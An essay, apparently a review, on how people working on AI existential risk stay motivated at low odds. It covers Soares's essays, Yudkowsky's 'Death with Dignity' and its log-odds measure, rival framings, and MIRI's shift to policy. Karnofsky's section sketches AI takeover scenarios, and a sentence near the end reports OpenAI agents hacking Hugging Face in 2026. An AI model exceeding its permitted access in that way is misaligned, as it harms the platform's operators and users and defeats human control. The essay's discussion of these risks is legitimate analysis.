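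This is good advice for someone who has already decided that the project is worth doing. Some of the hesitant programmers may have had better things to do, in which case their lack of enthusiasm was useful. Soares says that successful founders may work feverishly for fourteen hours a day. Someone that absorbed in a project is unlikely to notice a better one, so setting a date to reconsider the current project would be sensible.

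Soares uses "defiance" to mean a reflexive refusal to accept something bad in the world. A defiant child may wait for a good moment to resist but never wonders whether to resist. Similarly, a medical researcher might respond to a failed trial by asking what to try next against the disease. The researcher would still use the odds to choose which treatment to test, but not to reconsider whether the disease is worth fighting.

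Soares advises people to direct their defiance at states of the world, and usually not at other people. This matters in a group because a member who responds to every doubt with defiance will be hard to warn when the project is failing.

### Keeping an ordinary life

People working on a grim problem may feel that they ought to be grim all the time. Soares describes this as trying to set a "grim-o-meter" to match the state of the world. This doesn't work because the meter has a limited range, and the world contains so much suffering that it would be at its maximum most of the time. He suggests setting it to match the task at hand instead. A person can be serious during a difficult afternoon's work and then enjoy a picnic, even though the world is no better than it was that morning.

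One reader who had tried and struggled to detach the meter later asked how to do it. Suggestions included meditating, putting a to-do list on the wall, and starting useful work at once instead of first setting aside time to feel sad. Another person thought the best remedy was to work on the world's problems and take some comfort from doing what one can.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI, extended the point to practical decisions in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). He told people who feared that AI would destroy humanity to keep living largely normal lives. They should still save for retirement, have children if they wanted them, and avoid running up large debts in the belief that they would never have to be repaid. The world may well continue, and people who planned only for its end would then be in trouble. He also thought that abandoning ordinary life makes people worse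 off immediately.

The argument holds even for someone quite pessimistic. A person who sees a 60% chance of catastrophe before retirement still has a 40% chance of needing the money, which might justify saving less but not saving nothing. The same reasoning applies to long shots outside AI. If a project has a 7% chance of success, its members have a 93% chance of needing other work, and they will then be glad of any savings and friendships they have kept.

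### Whom the advice suits

Soares is describing attitudes that work for him, and other people may find them useless or harmful. Three people told him that his essays had broken their motivation. One cared less about the work, another could no longer force themselves to do it, and the third could no longer use guilt to motivate themselves.

Soares regarded this as partly intended. In *Replacing guilt* (2015), which introduced the series, he describes people who watch television for hours and then work out of shame the next day, and others who feel guilty whenever they stop before they collapse. He thought guilt could do harm in the long run and meant the later essays to supply a better motivation. That is a fair reply to the charge that he encourages burnout, but a person who loses the old motivation before finding a new one may have nothing to drive them for a while. Soares advised such people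 to push on and look for a new drive, because people "are not made of glass". But he told readers in a fragile state to consider ignoring the essay on recklessness.

Such warnings may not reach the people who need them. Scott Alexander's *Should You Reverse Any Advice You Hear?* suggests that people seek out advice they already follow too closely, as when dreamers read books about following their dreams and cautious people read about financial security. An essay praising recklessness may likewise appeal most to people who are already reckless.

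Yudkowsky had noticed a related problem in *Beware of Other-Optimizing*. A person reads nineteen web pages of enthusiastic self-improvement advice, finds two suggestions worth trying and fails miserably with them, even though the writers may all be telling the truth about what worked for them. Even *A summary of every Replacing Guilt post*, written by an admirer of the series, recommends that nearly everyone the writer knows spend five minutes on it, but guesses only that at least 20% should read further.

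An organiser should therefore be wary of choosing an attitude for the whole team. One member may work better after deciding to ignore the odds until the next review, while another may need shorter hours or a different job. Members can find out what helps them by trying a change for a few weeks, provided they can say that it isn't working without seeming to lack commitment.

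## “Death with Dignity” and the alternatives proposed to it

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". His 2018 post was about projects that would probably fail. By 2022 he thought humanity would almost certainly not survive advanced AI, and he wanted to give people a reason to keep working that did not depend on expecting to win.

He suggested changing the goal. Doubling a chance of survival that rounds to 0% leaves a chance that still rounds to 0%, so someone who works only for survival has little to look forward to. But they can also help humanity put up a better fight, and can succeed at that even if everyone dies. Yudkowsky called this kind of contribution dignity. One of his examples was the work of Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky expected the research to yield, at best, a speculative warning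 that an AI company's managers would find reasons to ignore, but he still thought it would be more dignified for humanity to have had it.

A commenter compared this with other ways to keep working at such odds. People could try to change their psychology, which is hard, or talk themselves into hope, which means believing something false. Or they could replace the all-or-nothing goal of survival with the goal of improving the odds, where they can make progress every week. Yudkowsky chose this last option, which is consistent with his 2018 rejection of false confidence. One risk is that someone pursuing the substitute goal may sometimes act differently from someone pursuing survival.

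### How much of it was a joke

The date and the title left many readers unsure whether Yudkowsky meant the post seriously. A MIRI employee then posted an explanation that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. Only the title and the final answer were jokes. In that answer, Yudkowsky pretends that the rest was an April Fool's joke. He was sincerely pessimistic, though he used the figure of 0% loosely. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it did not tell its researchers what odds to believe or how to motivate themselves.

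The employee also described how estimates at MIRI had changed. In 2014, according to a newspaper's paraphrase, Soares gave a 5% chance that people would program enough safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate of humanity's chances rose above 10% after a conference in Puerto Rico, where he was impressed by the spirit of cooperation and by some influential people's grasp of the problem. He lowered it again when the political situation got worse and he decided that those people understood less than he had thought.

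About a year before the post, five MIRI researchers answered a survey on the risk of catastrophe from AI. They put it at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so the most hopeful saw a 34% chance of avoiding one. Five people may not represent the staff, as the employee acknowledged. Still, all five were working on the problem even though they put the chance of success at less than half of Yudkowsky's 70% threshold. They were also paid, and had probably joined because they cared about the problem, so they weren't the ordinary members he had worried about in 2018. Anyone at MIRI who needed a 70% chance to keep working may have left before the survey.

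### Measuring dignity

Yudkowsky measured dignity by the change in the log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1−*p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. How much one bit raises the probability depends on the starting probability.

| Chance of survival | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 0.5 |
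| 25% | 40% | 15 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 80% | 89% | 9 |

A bit near the top of the table adds little by itself, but ten bits would raise a 0.1% chance to about 51%. The first would add a tenth of a percentage point and the last about 17 points. A small contribution can therefore matter a lot if other people supply the rest. Yudkowsky warned readers not to count on this, because he expected bad news to take bits away as well.

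With this measure, people who disagree about the odds can still agree about progress. One commenter imagined two people opening a combination lock in the dark, one who thinks it has three dials and one who thinks it has ten. If they learn the first digit, both can agree that they have gained 3.3 bits, although the second still expects to fail. Another commenter, who rejected most of the post's factual claims, liked the measure for this reason.

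But it doesn't show whether the work is worth doing. Raising the chance of survival from 25% to 40% is worth 150 times as much as raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%, and people with other uses for their time need to know which they are doing. Yudkowsky wrote that he had adjusted his own effort accordingly. He had worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when survival seemed roughly 50% likely and effort could change the probability most, and he was trying a little less hard now that survival seemed far less likely.

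### Why log odds are not a consistent goal

A commenter pointed out that anyone who maximised expected log odds would make strange choices. Suppose a gamble gives an even chance of ending up with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival. The overall chance of survival is 0.55%, which is better than a guaranteed 0.5%. But the average of the two log odds is the same as the log odds of about 0.32%, so someone maximising expected log odds would choose the guaranteed 0.5%, even though more people die on average under that choice.

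The same flaw can make ignorance look valuable. If the chance of survival is 0.55%, and a test would show whether it is 0.1% or 1%, running the test lowers the measure by an average of 0.8 bits even though it puts nobody in danger. At high probabilities the error is reversed, and the measure ranks an even gamble between 99% and 99.9% above a certain 99.5%, although the gamble gives only a 99.45% chance on average.

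One reply compared log odds to a gambler's money. A sensible gambler refuses a bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything and a 49% chance of bankruptcy, because taking it ten times would leave about a 0.1% chance of having any money left. Protecting what one has makes sense when there will be more chances to multiply it, and the reply works if those chances are real. If ten more bits were certain to arrive, the flat 0.5% would grow to about 84%, while the gamble would end at 51% or 91%, averaging 71%.

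But someone who was certain of gaining those ten bits would put the chance of survival at 84%, not 0.5%. The commenter made this point in general terms, and it is a serious problem for a pessimist, who by definition doesn't expect to gain the bits. The defenders' best answer was that log odds are a short-term guide for people who ultimately care about the probability. Used that way, they are a reasonable measure of small improvements while the odds are low. People should go back to ordinary probabilities when they face a gamble or decide whether to find something out.

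The tally motivates some people but not others. One reader said the post had helped persuade them to try to solve alignment. Another felt that working for dignity was "tantamount to giving up" and expected to fight less hard for it. The MIRI employees who replied did not insist that everyone adopt this attitude, and one advised people to try several and keep whichever worked.

### Convenient assumptions and desperate plans

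Yudkowsky expected some readers to respond to low odds by betting everything on a clever scheme. They might argue that everyone will die anyway if the scheme can't work, so they may as well assume it can.

He replied that people rarely stop at one such assumption. Each time they meet an unpleasant fact, they assume it away, and before long they are planning for an imaginary world. If a plan needs three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, there is only a 0.8% chance that all three are true. Yudkowsky also thought that surprises usually make things worse. An engineer who misunderstands rockets should expect the rocket to explode early, not to fly further than planned. He even said that an idea that seems to have a 40% chance of working in a field like alignment has no chance in practice. He gives no record of past ideas to support that claim, and people who think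 the field is less difficult can reasonably lower their estimates by less.

Yudkowsky thought that if humanity did survive, it would probably be through unplanned luck. People could take advantage of that luck only if they had kept their beliefs accurate and done careful work beforehand. A desperate scheme would use up the money, talent and trust they needed.

He had a similar answer for anyone tempted to lie or commit crimes to save the world. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote. If the plan will fail, there is no reason to do something wrong for it. This argument is weaker when the odds are better, because the unethical plan might succeed. His other argument applies at any odds. If well-meaning people lie about how much hope there is, nobody can rely on what they say, and people will struggle to coordinate when a real opportunity appears.

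### Playing to one's outs

Jeffrey Ladish, who also works on AI risk, agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked the name "death with dignity". In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he notes that a web search for "dying with dignity" brings up terminally ill people who choose to end their lives. He found this depressing and preferred the idea of playing to your outs, from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A losing player's outs are the unlikely draws that would still let them win. A player who is far behind and only tries to limit the damage will almost always lose, so a good player works out which draws could still win and prepares for one of them.

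Commenters objected that people facing a real problem do not know their outs, as card players often can. Suppose two of the 40 cards a player has left to draw from would win the game if drawn next, and the player gives up all defence to prepare for that 5% chance. If there was also a 10% chance that the opponent was weaker than feared and the defence would have held, the player has given up that 10% chance for a 5% chance that was easier to see.

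Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find and said he knew of none. He was working on things that an out would probably require, and he thought people often had to spend most of their time looking for one. He also distinguished assuming that a plan will work from working on one necessary part of it. If survival requires both a technical advance and a treaty, a diplomat can work on the treaty while believing that the technical advance will probably never come.

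A more worrying objection was that the phrase might encourage reckless people. Doing great damage is much easier than solving alignment, so the harm done by a few readers who mistook a violent plan for an out could outweigh the good work of many others it inspired. Ladish took the concern seriously but replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo. His example is not very reassuring, since this Japanese cult killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

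"Dignity" may have one practical advantage. A commenter suggested that when two plans both seem to leave survival at 0%, people can still sense which is more dignified, and that the word inclines them towards caution. This helps only if what feels dignified also improves the odds, and a moving public gesture might feel dignified but achieve nothing. Ladish was confident only that his own phrase suited him and people like him.

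### Disputing the odds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, questioned the pessimism itself in a 2023 essay arguing that "success without dignity" was possible. He gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the groups working on catastrophic AI risk hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries.

He thought that AI systems about as capable as people might be easy to align. Developers could test them heavily and use some systems to look for faults in others. If that worked, large numbers of safe systems could do alignment research, help demonstrate the danger convincingly, or fix security holes before dangerous systems exploited them.

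Karnofsky considered three main objections. AI might move far beyond human ability before the safe systems had time to help. Even human-level systems might already have harmful ambitions. And a few dangerous systems might cause a catastrophe even if safe ones outnumbered them. He thought each objection was less than 50% likely to be right. If each had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all three were wrong would be about 22%, so his view is compatible with a great deal of danger.

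Yudkowsky might see this picture as a series of convenient assumptions, and Karnofsky granted that it could be vague and wishful. But Karnofsky used it to argue that failure isn't nearly certain, which requires only a plausible story. He wasn't telling anyone to plan as if it were true.

The disagreement affects what people should work on. If only a miracle can help, it makes sense to try to gain time and look for brilliant researchers with new ideas. If the odds are middling, ordinary improvements in security, communication and relations with regulators are also very useful. Karnofsky suspected that some people preferred the first view because it let them avoid unpleasant work such as public relations.

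### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI took up some of that work itself. In 2020 Soares had written that the research it began in 2017 had largely failed. In 2023 MIRI began to put policy and communication ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Its chief executive wrote that this was very unlikely to save humanity but that every other plan they knew of seemed even less likely to. Someone trying to add as many bits as possible would also choose the plan that seemed most likely to work, even if its chances were very low.

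The change also reversed part of the 2022 post. Yudkowsky had written there that getting people to listen was not the main problem, because if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. An international halt would bind Facebook too, but MIRI had thought one unlikely. After ChatGPT came out, politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In 2023, the majority leader opened a US Senate forum by asking attendees for their probability of doom.

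Yudkowsky had told people to be ready for this sort of welcome surprise. It supports his advice only modestly, since people who had never heard of his idea of dignity could have noticed the same opportunity, and governments have not agreed to a halt.

In MIRI's later statements, the danger depends on what people choose to do. In *The Problem*, a MIRI introduction to the subject, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that they expect building superintelligence with anything like current methods to cause human extinction, but that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert it. Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They place their hope in nobody building it, and title the last chapter "Where There's Life, There's Hope".

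The book became a bestseller. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI suggested that donors could use this to judge whether the organisation could succeed at something new. One bestseller is weak evidence of whether MIRI can influence governments, but outsiders can at least check it. People also still refer to the 2022 joke. Kraus's (2025) review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, begins with the announcement of "death with dignity".

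### Reasons to continue in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Ruby, a LessWrong writer, published a collection of other people's approaches to confronting doom, with comments on each. In a companion essay, *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby compares the situation to having a terminally ill relative, except that the diagnosis covers everyone, including Ruby's infant daughter.

Ruby tries to let the grief exist alongside meals, music and time with family, and refuses to find hope by adjusting beliefs or avoiding the subject. Ruby describes the work as "creating space for miracles", which is close to Yudkowsky's advice. Ruby also warns that people may exaggerate the danger for comfort, a temptation the 2022 post largely omits. Uncertainty can be harder to bear than a settled expectation of disaster, and bad news hurts less when one has no hope to lose. Ruby thought the chance of getting lucky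 might be 3% or 5% and didn't know enough to rule it out.

Estimates of the risk still differ enormously. In DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a newspaper profile from the time of the book, Yudkowsky told the journalist there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One more bit would add half a percentage point to the chance of survival on Yudkowsky's figure and about 17 points on Irving's. Someone who shares Irving's view needs a special reason to continue much less.

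Soares's most recent estimate is also very pessimistic. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, Gioino (2026) reports that he said in October that there seemed to be a more than 50% chance that humanity had less than ten years left. He compared his confidence to expecting to lose to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen without knowing which piece would deliver checkmate. Yet he also said, "I don't think it's inevitable." These statements are consistent if he is almost sure what superintelligence would do but less sure that anyone will build it. For example, a 60% chance that someone builds it within ten years and a 95% chance that it then kills everyone would give a 57% chance of extinction.

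To explain why he continues, Soares cited C. S. Lewis's 1948 essay about living with the atomic bomb. Lewis hoped that if the bomb came, people would be doing ordinary things such as playing tennis. Soares would like them to be lobbying their governments for treaties. That reason, much like the appeal to dignity, would hold even if the lobbying failed, but he also sees some chance of success. He told the interviewer that he took hope from an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because it demonstrated part of his argument to the public without, as far as anyone knew, doing lasting harm.

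Mowshowitz advises continuing to save for retirement, but Gioino reports that Soares has paid nothing into his pension account for about ten years.

The public language has become more combative since 2022. Soares (2026) called for immediate action in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. A day later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away 1,000 electronic copies for the book's anniversary, "in celebration of still being alive and fighting", and asked for "all hands on deck".

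In *Giving Up on Saving the World*, Worley (2026) writes that he has decided to stop trying to protect the world from superintelligent AI after 25 years. He recalls deciding at 19 to devote his life to this work, after online discussions with Yudkowsky in 2001. For years he worked on it on nights and weekends while employed at start-ups. He later wrote a book of philosophy, finished in 2026, that he hoped would help others in the field.
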